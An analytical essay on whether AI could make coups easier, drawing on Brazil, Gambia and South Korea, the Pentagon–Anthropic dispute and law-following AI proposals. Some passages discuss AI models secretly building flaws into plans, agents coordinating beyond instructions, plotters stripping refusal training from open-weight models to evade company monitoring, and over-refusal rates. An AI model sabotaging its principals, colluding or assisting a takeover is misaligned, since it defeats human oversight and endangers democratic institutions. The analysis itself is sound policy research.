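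The court later convicted members of other groups. Correio Braziliense's *STF condena “kids pretos”* (2025) covers nine defendants from a group that prosecutors accused of planning to kill officials and of pressing the Army High Command to join. Correio Braziliense's *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (2025) lists another general, the former head of the federal highway police and a former intelligence director at the justice ministry. These people knew how the Brazilian state worked and had helped to run it.

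The plotters did not have the support of the army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes. He and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, told police that Bolsonaro had discussed his plans with them at secret meetings and that they had refused. They said the navy commander had promised troops, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). Baptista recalled that Bolsonaro became "scared" when he saw how little military support he had. DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup* reports that Baptista told police there might well have been a coup attempt if Freire Gomes had agreed.

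Prosecutor General Paulo Gonet also said the plotters abandoned their plan at the last minute because they could not win over the army's commander, according to AP's *Brazilian Supreme Court panel orders ex President Bolsonaro to stand trial* (2025). Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF) quoted a recording in which one defendant said an armed team had been waiting only for the president's signature when the generals withdrew their support.

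The two commanders had an obvious interest in saying they had refused, and the prosecutors had an interest in showing that the plot was serious. But the defendant's recording supports the commanders' account, and he had no reason to flatter them. In the recording, he accused the generals of taking bribes from Lula's party.

Bolsonaro's sentence of 27 years and three months is still in dispute. A law passed in 2026 stops courts from adding together the penalties for a coup and for violently abolishing the democratic order, which would cut his sentence by six and a half years, according to GZH's *Saiba como fica a situação de Jair Bolsonaro* (2026). On 6 December 2026 a majority of the full Supreme Court voted to uphold the law, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). The law does not shorten his sentence automatically, because a court would have to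 recalculate it, according to The Rio Times' *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law* (2026).

Punishment affects whether people join a coup, even though it doesn't make them any more or less expert. In the two-commander game, joining a failed coup cost an officer 6, so he joined only if he was more than 60 per cent sure of his colleague. If a lighter sentence cut that cost to 4, he would need to be only 50 per cent sure. Luttwak has also come to put more weight on motives, and wrote in 2016 that corruption was a major omission from his original book. A president's salary alone is hardly worth dying for, but corruption can make a president a billionaire.

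### What an honest adviser would do

A capable AI adviser would probably have questioned whether Sanneh could count on 160 soldiers. It might have asked how many had confirmed, what they would lose by staying at home, and why a captain who had promised to help had stopped answering his phone. If Sanneh had listened, he might have called off the attack.

Good advice from AI could reduce the number of coup attempts while raising the share that succeed. Suppose there are ten plots a year. Five are hopeless, with a 5 per cent chance of success, and five are serious, with a 35 per cent chance. On average, they produce 5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.35 = 2 successful coups. If AI persuades the hopeless plotters to give up and doesn't help the others, the total falls to 1.75. If it also raises the serious plotters' chance to 45 per cent, the total is 2.25, only an eighth more than without AI, even though the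 success rate has more than doubled, from 20 to 45 per cent.

Plotters may not listen to advice. One of Sanneh's men, a former army captain, told him that attacking the palace with so few people was suicidal, and then left. Sanneh asked him not to tell the others. Sanneh's financier was pressing him to act, and each extra day in hiding increased the risk of discovery. A leader in that position could ignore an AI as easily as Sanneh ignored the captain, or keep rephrasing the question until he got a more encouraging answer.

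### Persuading officers

If plotters mainly lack support, persuasion should be the most valuable skill AI could offer them. Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that several recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. He recalled one that compared the upvotes AI and human commenters received on Reddit.

Upvoting a post carries no risk and can be done anonymously, but an officer who agrees to join a coup risks prison or death. He also has to trust that the person asking is not a government agent, and a well-written message from a stranger does not give him a reason to. It might make him more suspicious, because the intelligence services could use the same AI to write invitations that test officers' loyalty.

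Experiments on political persuasion usually measure an average change across many people. Changing the minds of three voters in a hundred can decide an election, but a plot is different because one unpersuaded person can report it. Suppose plotters need 45 officers, one in ten of those they approach agrees, and each approach carries a 1 per cent risk that the officer tells the authorities. They have to approach 450 officers, and the chance that nobody reports them is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 per cent. Even if AI raises the share who agree by half, to 15 per cent, they still need 300 approaches, and the chance that nobody reports them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

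Plotters would gain far more from AI that made officers less likely to report them. If it cut the risk of each approach being reported from 1 to 0.2 per cent, 300 approaches would all stay secret about 55 per cent of the time. But studies of whether people like a comment or change their minds about a policy are poor evidence of whether an officer will keep a dangerous secret.

Plotters avoid approaching hundreds of people by concentrating on commanders who can bring their units with them, so how well AI persuades people on average matters even less. In Brazil, the president asked the heads of the three services for their support. One agreed and two, including Freire Gomes, refused. AI might have drafted a better argument, but Freire Gomes told police he had always made clear that the military could not reverse the election result. A far more persuasive system could perhaps have changed his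 mind, but it would have had to overcome his own judgement and whatever he knew about his fellow generals' views.

AI persuasion looks more useful to a ruler who wants public support for removing limits on his power than to coup plotters, because he can succeed by slightly changing many people's opinions. He also doesn't need to keep his messages secret, so nobody can betray him by reporting that the campaign exists.

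### Strategy over one night or several years

Strategic advice also seems to favour the incumbent. In his AXRP interview, Davidson described a self-coup as a long struggle between a leader and the institutions that constrain him, with setbacks on both sides. A leader with better AI than his opponents would have an advantage at each stage.

A small advantage in each contest adds up over many contests. Suppose a president has to win six in a row, over court appointments, elections and new laws, with an even chance in each. His chance of winning all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If better advice raises his chance in each contest to 65 per cent, his overall chance rises to about 7.5 per cent, nearly five times as high. If his opponents get equally good advice, his overall chance may fall back to 1.6 per cent. A real president can lose a contest and try again, so these figures exaggerate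 the difficulty, but the advantage would still accumulate.

An adviser has fewer chances to help with a military coup, because the result may depend on a few choices officers make within hours. To forecast those choices, an AI system would need to know who resents whom, who has made private promises and who is bluffing. Public records contain little of this. A head of state could give his system personnel files, intercepted messages and informers' reports, although officers would hide their views there too. Exiles like Sanneh would have to rely on what friends inside the army told them, and AI cannot correct false information it has no way to check.

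If officers trusted the forecast, it could also fulfil itself, as in Davidson and colleagues' scenario of a compromised advice system.

### Breaking into networks

The clearest evidence that AI has recently become much more skilled comes from hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company said that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Some of the flaws the new model found had gone undetected through decades of human review and millions of automated tests.

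AI can therefore do work that until recently required expert hackers. A small group with no experts of its own could use such a model to attempt intrusions that were previously beyond it. But finding flaws in software is not enough by itself to disable an army. Its networks may have active defenders, and its commanders can still give orders by telephone, by radio or in person if the networks fail.

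Hacking would also help with only part of a coup. It might reveal which officers were unhappy, interrupt a government's communications or put a false order on a trusted channel. But hacking a colonel's computer would not give plotters command of his regiment. If his soldiers know him and he is free to speak to them, he can tell them that the order was false. Hacking would matter far more if weapons were controlled directly through the network, because plotters might then not need soldiers to cooperate.

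A government's own experts can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its systems, and if they do so first, plotters may gain nothing. But governments differ greatly in how well they maintain their systems, so plotters probably gain most in states that already have the weakest institutions and the most coups.

### Help that leaves a record

AI models usually run on computers that their users don't control. A company that offers a model online can keep records of what people ask, train the model to refuse certain requests, and report suspected crimes to the police. Plotters who used such a service instead of a human adviser would have one fewer person who might betray them, but the company might report them instead.

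Suppose plotters could use AI in place of five human advisers, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposing them. The chance that all five advisers would keep the secret is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. If the AI company had a 15 per cent chance of detecting and reporting the plot, using AI would lower the chance of secrecy to 85 per cent. In this example, AI improves secrecy only if the company's chance of detecting and reporting the plot is below about 10 per cent.

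Nobody knows what the real chance would be. But the plots in the Gambia and Brazil both left digital evidence without AI. Sanneh's group kept its plan online, where members opened it through a link, and prosecutors in Brazil used a defendant's recorded words against him. A long series of conversations with an AI adviser could be worse for plotters than either, because it might contain the plan, the names and the plotters' doubts in one place.

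Detection does not guarantee that anyone will act. The FBI knew that Sanneh talked about overthrowing Jammeh, but American law protects such talk, and the journalist Adam Goldman told NPR that agents had no evidence that Sanneh was buying weapons or planning an attack. An AI company would face the same difficulty with far more people, since most users who ask about coups, like most of Luttwak's readers, are not planning one.

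Refusals are also easier to design for some plots than for others. A request for help to storm a palace plainly involves a crime. But Freire Gomes told police that at one meeting Bolsonaro said he wanted a commission to investigate the "legality of the electoral process". A president's lawyer could ask a model to draft the decree for such a commission without mentioning a coup. Even the judges, who had all the evidence, disagreed, and Justice Luiz Fux denied that the crime of attempting a coup had taken place. A model would have to decide whether to help within seconds, with only the user's account of the facts.

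Reporting has a further limit, because the police usually answer to the government. A company that reports a colonel's plot protects the incumbent, but if the incumbent is the one plotting, there may be no safe authority to tell. A company might also hesitate to report the colonel to a dictator who tortures suspects. The US government had a similar concern in 2014, when it warned another country rather than the Gambia, partly because it feared that Jammeh would arrest Americans, according to NPR.

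### Who gets the best models

These safeguards affect people differently because people use different models. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class to the public, with additional safeguards. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best public ones.

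| Access | Who gains most | What could still expose or stop a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Public model run by a company | People without their own experts | Refusals, records and reports to the police |
| Restricted release | Selected organisations and their governments | The company's terms and monitoring |
| Unreleased model | Company leaders, and officials who can demand access | Colleagues, inspectors and internal records |
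| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | Human accomplices and ordinary policing |

A restricted release can help defenders if they use the time to repair their systems. Plotters who wait some months for an open-weight model with similar abilities may then find the weaknesses fixed. Waiting would not be hard, since Sanneh's group had spent more than a year preparing. But a restricted release also gives the selected organisations a temporary advantage, and a government with early access could use the model against domestic opponents as well as foreign hackers.

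Open-weight models are the best option for a small group that wants to avoid a company's monitoring, because the group can run one privately and try to remove its training to refuse. But the group's opponents can download the same model, so the group gains secrecy but no lasting lead in ability, and it still has to find soldiers.

Unreleased models give an advantage to people who already have power. A chief executive may be able to decide who reads the records of his own conversations, and a head of state might demand confidentiality along with access. A model's refusals would restrain such a user only if he could not order the company to remove them. A head of state is also the person most likely to have what Sanneh lacked, an army that takes his orders by default. In Brazil even that was not enough, because the general who had to pass on the orders refused.

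## Can machines replace the soldiers and officials a takeover needs?

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, got further than Bolsonaro had. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. Many of the soldiers and officials he relied on refused, stalled or did as little as they could, and lawmakers forced him to back down before morning. The strong version of the argument about AI depends on whether machines could do the work of such soldiers and officials, and whether the machines would obey.

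### A president whose troops held back

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Its judgment, translated in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes what he ordered. Soldiers flew to the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Police blocked the entrances, so some lawmakers climbed the fences and others never got in. While too few lawmakers were inside to hold a vote, Yoon told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the door and pull them out. The defence minister told military counterintelligence to locate the Speaker and party leaders for possible arrest. Other troops went to the election commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer system.

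By about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber, according to The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*. They voted unanimously to lift martial law. The motion needed 151 votes in the 300-member Assembly, so it would have failed if soldiers and police had kept out 40 more lawmakers. An opposition aide said the troops had seemed to deliberately ignore the lawmakers coming in.

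In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), the law professor Yoomin Won names some of those who held back. The table draws on this work.

| Person | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let the helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times, because nobody would clearly state their purpose |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring the lawmakers out | Told his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly |
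| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that the search would be illegal |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | Set up a joint command room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and her corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help to arrest people on a list | Did nothing |
| Cho Ji-ho, police chief | Send police to the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Sent the police but made no arrests |

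Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 23:40, which left the soldiers 82 minutes to prevent the 01:02 vote instead of about two hours.

Reluctance was only one reason the plan failed. Thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The trial court that later convicted Yoon also thought he had not planned very carefully and had tried to limit the use of force, according to 한's *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송* (2026). A more ruthless president might have got the same army to do more. But the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, which is unusually direct support for the view that rulers need willing subordinates.

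Most of these subordinates partly obeyed. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, sent his troops to the Assembly but defied an order to drag the lawmakers out. He said he had judged the order clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He later testified that Yoon himself had given him the order over a secure phone, which the former defence minister denied, according to The Korea Times (2025). In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). By then the defence ministry had honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders.

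Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. The judge twice stressed that the essence of the case was sending troops to the legislature, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026). Yoon denies that he meant to overthrow the constitutional order. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using the presidential security forces to resist arrest, is already final, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

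In one of the cases against Yoon, an appeals court sentenced him on 4 December 2026 to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korea's balloons full of rubbish. The drones carried no pilots, but the operation still needed accomplices, and the court also sentenced the former defence minister and the former head of military counterintelligence.

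### Armed machines and the people behind them

Heather Roff argued in 2016, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, could free a ruler from depending on human enforcers. She drew on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. Anyone who rules by violence has to keep his enforcers content, and human enforcers can become jealous, corrupt or dissatisfied. Autonomous weapons do not have to be rewarded. A ruler who connected them to systems that track people's movements and recognise their faces might also be able to intimidate supporters he used to reward. Roff expected the technology to spread, and thought authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to buy it for use at home.

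She anticipated the objection that rulers also need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. She answered that every system of repression so far has relied on people, so we can learn little from the past about one that does not. She accepted that people might rise up against automated terror, but thought a ruler with plenty of natural resources or foreign aid might still survive.

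A reader's comment below the essay describes a scenario much closer to existing technology, in which riot-control robots still need remote operators. There would be fewer operators than riot police, they would be in no physical danger, and digital records would show exactly what each of them did. They could work unarmed in a few buildings, supervised by a small number of armed loyalists. The ruler would still need people, but he would have to trust far fewer of them with weapons.

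Armies already have many of the machines they would need to replace soldiers. The war in Ukraine made armed drones a standard weapon, and ground robots there have carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and sometimes attacked. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an attack without infantry. But people operated those machines remotely. Software can guide some drones through the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the radio link, but crews still do most of the steering and nearly all the loading, charging and repair.

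A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the operators. A force that must guard 500 posts in a capital day and night needs 1,500 soldiers working eight-hour shifts. If charging and repairs limit each robot to eight hours a day, it would need the same number of robots. At one technician for every ten robots, it would also need 150 technicians.

| How the robots are controlled | Operators | Technicians | People needed |
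|---|---|---|---|
| One operator for each working robot | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
| One operator for ten working robots | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| No operators | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Autonomy reduces the number of people a plotter needs, but remote control alone would not. Even in the last row of the table, the plotter needs 150 people who know how the machines work and could disable them. That is a large conspiracy if they all have to know the plan. But a technician who replaces batteries in a garage may not know what the robots are doing in the city, and would never have to face a crowd as the Korean soldiers did.

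The operators would also gain a power that riot police lack. If each operator supervises ten robots, a walkout by 30 operators would leave 300 robots unsupervised. Whether the robots would then stop depends on how their designers programmed them to behave without supervision.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when a machine takes over one job, it makes other jobs more valuable, so military AI does not simply substitute for people. Cars replaced horses, but only after people had built roads, garages and petrol stations. By the same reasoning, an army that automates its weapons will need more data, procedures and support staff. The article also argues that AI works well in business partly because companies have plentiful data, many chances to practise and a stable legal order, while wars are rare, confusing and lawless.

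The article revives a warning by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile defence system would have left them no time to do so. A force of robots built to seize a capital would present a similar problem, because its owner could hardly rehearse the attack in public and its first real use would have to succeed.

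This is a good argument against expecting a sudden, flawless takeover by machines. The article's doubts about what AI can do are less convincing now, since it described the revolution in military AI as always ten years away. Its reasoning also suggests that a capital city, where Roff's ruler would use his machines, may suit AI better than a battlefield. The article predicts that armies will use AI mostly where institutions are strong, and a capital in peacetime has accurate maps, working networks, identity records and cameras.

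Holding a city would still be much harder than taking a building. Someone has to search offices, detain ministers without killing them, deal with crowds and keep the electricity on. No state is known to have a force that could do all this without soldiers. If the mechanization study is a guide, a partly automated army would not be easy to seize either, though the armoured vehicles in that study all had crews. For now, armed machines can reduce the number of people who have to be willing to shoot and put those people further from their targets.

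### Automating the civil service

Officials do work that a ruler needs, such as collecting taxes, paying soldiers and drafting orders. They also supply legal authority, which is harder to automate. Yoon had to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law, and the prime minister and the relevant ministers had to sign the declaration, but they did not. The courts found that he later falsified the official proclamation to hide the missing steps and then destroyed it. An AI model could have drafted the papers, but that would not have made the declaration any more legal.

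AI can clearly do the office work. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to offer them to all three branches of the federal government. As AI takes over drafting, record-keeping and analysis, the remaining officials may find it harder to obstruct a leader by working slowly.

In February 2025 the researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* that this process had already become a seizure of power in the United States. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, was cutting federal staff and taking control of agencies' computer systems, while officials promised that AI would make the government more efficient. Salvaggio (2025) called this a coup conducted "cubicle by cubicle" and thought the administration was using automation to make spending decisions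 that the Constitution gives to Congress.

In Salvaggio's account, the AI only has to seem a plausible replacement for long enough to justify dismissing people, whether or not it works. The staff take with them their knowledge of how the agency operates and what it is for, and whoever writes the new system's instructions can then change the agency's purpose. If the system then fails, the agency depends even more on the companies that can repair it.

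The administration presented the cuts as a way to reduce waste. Its defenders could also say that voters had elected the president to run the executive branch, and that reducing its staff is no more a coup than enlarging it. Whether the cuts were a coup depends on whether they were legal and whether they removed real checks on the president. Illegal cuts that removed such checks could be a self-coup. If the cuts removed checks but were lawful or legally doubtful, they would be closer to authoritarian consolidation, and cuts that Congress and the courts could still reverse might be neither. Salvaggio wrote less than three weeks after the inauguration, so much of his essay is a forecast.

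His argument is more useful for separating two effects that are easily confused. A ruler who uses AI to do the work of dismissed officials removes a possible source of resistance and keeps a functioning state. If he only uses AI as an excuse to dismiss them, he still removes that resistance, but their work goes undone. This second approach requires hardly any technology, so it could happen much sooner. But it weakens the state, and he cannot rely on offices that have stopped functioning to pay an army or track down opponents.

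### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The limits on what a government could order used to depend partly on the people who did the work, but they may depend on a company when its AI does the work instead. The US Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic fell out over such limits in 2026. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

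Anthropic's terms for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that its models could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto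 over the department, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use emergency legislation to force it to provide its models without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had misused one of those laws. She noted that the government had conceded the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model.

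The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. For the argument about coups, the court's reasoning matters more than the outcome. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted as reasonable the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It did not require the developer to have any hostile intent. At a hearing in May, one judge had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

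The evidence of refusals was thin. Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency. The California order describes what appears to be the same incident, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited.

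In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

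The department has a reasonable case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thinks a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. He therefore rejected the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). People who worry about takeovers by company leaders have another reason to agree with him, because a chief executive who can veto military operations has gained considerable power.

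The government makes the first judgement about what is lawful. A president planning a self-coup would have lawyers willing to say that his orders were legal, and a contract for all lawful uses would give the supplier little ground to object. The ruling in Washington also gives companies a commercial reason to build models that never refuse a military request. South Korea gave medals to soldiers who balked at an illegal order, but the American department saw a danger in a model that might balk. Nobody in this dispute proposed a system with singular loyalty to the president, but buyers who treat every refusal as a defect could end up with something close to it.

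### Would AI be a dependable accomplice?

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Ten copies of one AI model in those posts would probably all react to the order in the same way, so the chance that all ten obey would stay close to 90 per cent. Scattered refusals like those that slowed Yoon's troops would largely disappear, but if the model refused, the whole operation would stop at once.

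The plotter could also test a model beforehand by giving the order to a copy in private, then rewording it and trying again if the copy refused. A colonel, by contrast, would remember being asked and might tell someone.

Such tests are only useful if the model behaves the same way in a real coup. In its order on the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that models like Claude can respond in ways that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. The risk is greater when a model works with little or no human supervision, as it might have to during a coup. One of the appeals judges in Washington called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported.

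That should worry a plotter. A model with doubts about his plan might give him a plausible schedule with a flaw that he would discover during the coup. A human accomplice can do the same, as the Korean police and soldiers did when they carried out orders halfheartedly, but a plotter knows roughly what human reluctance looks like. Anthropic could learn of the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and correct them because they were open, but a plotter might not notice a hidden flaw in time.

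The chance of a hidden flaw is weak protection against a coup, though, because a model might just as well follow an order to help surround a parliament. Developers also have good reason to prevent hidden sabotage, since nobody wants an assistant that secretly does bad work. If they prevent it but keep open refusals, a model can still obstruct plotters by refusing to help. If they remove the refusals too, they make the plotters' job easier.

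Using many AI agents at once would add to the uncertainty. A plotter who relied on hundreds of them would need them to keep his secret, stay within his plan and stop when told. If they began to coordinate on something he had not asked for, he might find out too late to prevent it.

But this kind of disobedience might not save the government. Agents that exceeded their instructions to achieve a goal could help a plotter if the goal was a successful coup, and they might carry on after human accomplices had lost their nerve.

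A plotter therefore could not be sure what his AI systems would do during a coup. That uncertainty should deter a cautious plotter more than a desperate one. It may also shrink quickly, since every developer is trying to make its models more reliable. Unless someone designs them otherwise, models that follow a lawful government's instructions more reliably will also do so for an unlawful one.

### Machines that obey the law

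In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents to obey the law even when the person giving the orders wants them to break it, especially if the agents do government work. They want to avoid what they call AI henchmen, which are loyal to their users and will commit crimes for them. A law-following agent need not have any political views. Like a conscientious official, it would help its superior with lawful tasks and refuse illegal ones.

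The proposal fits the Korean case well in one respect. Several of the people who obstructed Yoon were applying ordinary rules, which a machine could also apply. Colonel Kim wanted to know the purpose of a flight before approving it, and the legal officers wanted a proper basis for a search.

Other decisions that night were harder. South Korean presidents can declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months, until April, to rule that Yoon had done so illegally. A robot could not have waited for that ruling, but it might have avoided having to judge the declaration by refusing a short list of acts that remain illegal in any emergency. The list would include stopping lawmakers from voting on martial law, because the Constitution gives them the right to demand that the president lift it. A robot following that rule would have refused the order Kwak defied, but probably not the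 earlier order to fly to the Assembly, which a commander could describe as providing security.

The description matters because a machine may have no information except what its commander gives it. The former defence minister maintains that he never ordered anyone to drag out lawmakers. If commanders can give a robot an innocent version of the same instruction, the robot needs an independent way to identify who is inside the building.

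Even courts with years to consider the facts disagree. A trial court sentenced Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years for his part in the affair, which an appeals court reduced to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back, finding that helping to create the appearance of a proper cabinet meeting did not by itself prove that he meant to subvert the Constitution. In the United States, two courts reached opposite results within a month on closely related versions of the same government decision about Anthropic. An AI system told only to follow the law would have had to guess which court would prevail.

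A system that guesses too cautiously will refuse lawful orders. Suppose a military system receives 1,000 orders, ten of which are illegal. If it refuses 90 per cent of the illegal orders and 2 per cent of the lawful ones, it will refuse nine illegal orders and about 20 lawful ones. More than two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, and some might come in the middle of a battle. The appeals court in Washington took a version of this danger seriously. Referring doubtful orders to a person would reduce mistakes, but this safeguard depends on whom the system asks, and in a self-coup the obvious person to ask is the one giving the illegal order.

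A ruler could also change the law before using the machines. Russia exempts its security agencies from the limits on biometric data, so even if the Moscow metro's facial recognition system were designed to follow the law, it could still find protesters for the police.

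## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim

Nobody has yet documented a coup that depended on AI, so the argument rests on older coups and guesses about future AI. Researchers can test it only where rival positions make different predictions. The table shows what each position predicts as AI spreads. Singh and De Bruin wrote about coups rather than AI, so the two middle columns extend their reasoning to AI.

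| Measure | AI replaces accomplices | Expectations decide coups | Force and loyalty decide coups | AI strengthens rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More, once armies automate | More if officers trust AI channels, fewer if fakes make them doubt everything | Little change until AI controls weapons | Fewer |
| Success rate | Higher for whoever has the best AI | Depends on who controls trusted channels | Depends on which armed units fight | Lower for outsiders |
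| Rank of plotters | More people with no troops | More junior officers, if AI lets them reach the whole army | Still commanders of strong units | Mostly the ruler's inner circle |
| Number of conspirators | Far fewer | Fewer planners, but as many bystanders to convince | Little change | Fewer, because recruiting is riskier |
| Self-coups and military coups | Both rise | No clear difference | Self-coups succeed where the guard obeys the ruler | Self-coups rise, military coups fall |
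| Regime survival | Shorter where machines obey a plotter | More sudden collapses | Longer where rival forces stay loyal | Longer |

Some of these results would be ambiguous. Plots might involve fewer people because AI had replaced accomplices or because surveillance had made recruiting too dangerous. If AI were replacing accomplices, small plots should become more common, whereas surveillance should make them rarer.

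The row on self-coups needs data that the standard coup lists leave out. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on how leaders gain and keep power, includes a new dataset of self-coups from 1945 to 2024. In the essays that Powell and colleagues collected on the Capitol attack, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba suggest sorting such events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in power, and by whether the means are ostensibly constitutional. With these categories, researchers could record a president who used AI to escape limits on his power through apparently legal steps.

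### How long a change in coup counts would take to show

Counting coups is a difficult way to test the claim because coups are rare and their yearly totals vary a great deal by chance. If attempts happen independently at a steady average rate, the total over a period typically varies by about the square root of the number expected. At five attempts a year, we would expect 100 in 20 years, and any total from 90 to 110 would be unremarkable.

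Suppose a researcher knows the old rate and wants to detect a rise. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (a one-sided 5 per cent test) and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise (80 per cent power). The time she needs is roughly:

*years = (1.645 × √old rate + 0.842 × √new rate)² ÷ (new rate − old rate)²*

If coup attempts rose by a quarter, from 5 to 6.25 a year, a researcher would need about 21 years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, using a one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The calculation is (3.68 + 2.10)² ÷ 1.25², where 3.68 is 1.645 × √5 and 2.10 is 0.84 × √6.25. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

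The current rate of coup attempts is lower, at about three a year. Powell and Thyne's list includes 17 attempts from 2018 to October 2023, based on totals given by Albrecht and colleagues and VOA.

| Old rate | Rise of 25% | Rise of 50% | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts a year | 21 years | 6 years | Under 2 years |
| 3 attempts a year | 36 years | 10 years | About 3 years |

Coup counts could therefore show a large effect of AI fairly soon, but a moderate one might go undetected for a generation. These figures are optimistic, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. If a researcher had to estimate it from an equally long earlier period, detecting a rise from 3 to 3.75 coups a year would take about 74 years of data from each period.

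Coups also cluster in time. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reports that no year between 2015 and 2020 had more than two successful coups, while 2021 had five. If successful coups were independent and averaged one a year, a year with five or more would come about once in 270 years. A researcher who tested for a change in 2021 would therefore have found one, even though AI chatbots were not yet in wide use. If clustering doubled the variance of the yearly totals, the 36 years in the table would become about 71.

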